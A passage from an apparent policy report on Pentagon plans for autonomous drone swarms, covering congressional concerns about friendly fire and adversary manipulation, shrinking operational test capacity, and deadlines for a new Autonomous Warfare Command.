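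Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) argues for more caution in a letter to the Pentagon. He warns that an enemy could manipulate "hastily fielded systems" into causing incidents, which might lead other countries to restrict American access to bases or airspace. He also asks how the new directive will prevent friendly fire, and questions whether 90 days is enough time to analyse the risks. The Senate committee takes a position between the two, because its bill encourages wide use of autonomous weapons but sets criteria for testing them.

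Armed forces learn best from using a swarm when its failures are frequent, easy to see and not too damaging. The blocked drones at Fort Campbell met all three conditions, and researchers used their logs to help work out better launch arrangements. A chain of mistaken attacks might meet none of them. It could appear for the first time in a crisis, when a commander launches several hundred drones that have never flown together. Armed forces could therefore field small or unarmed swarms early, issue few firing permits at first, and increase the numbers as the evidence grows. However, this would slow down a commander who needs a large swarm at once.

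#### Less testing capacity, tighter deadlines

The Pentagon has been shrinking the office that would check much of this evidence. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive. The Pentagon's budget request in 2026 proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate's draft bill would nevertheless make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies.

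The deadlines are close. In a memo of 30 September 2026, Hegseth directed the department to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027, and the Army wants to speed up the fielding of several kinds of autonomous system by fiscal year 2028 (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). An internal memo has since added earlier deadlines for setting up the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

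The Senate's version of such a command would have the authority to run its own operational tests. That could speed up testing, because the testers would work closely with the units that use the swarms. But the command would be responsible both for getting swarms into service and for judging whether they are ready, while the independent office that might challenge its judgement would have far fewer staff.
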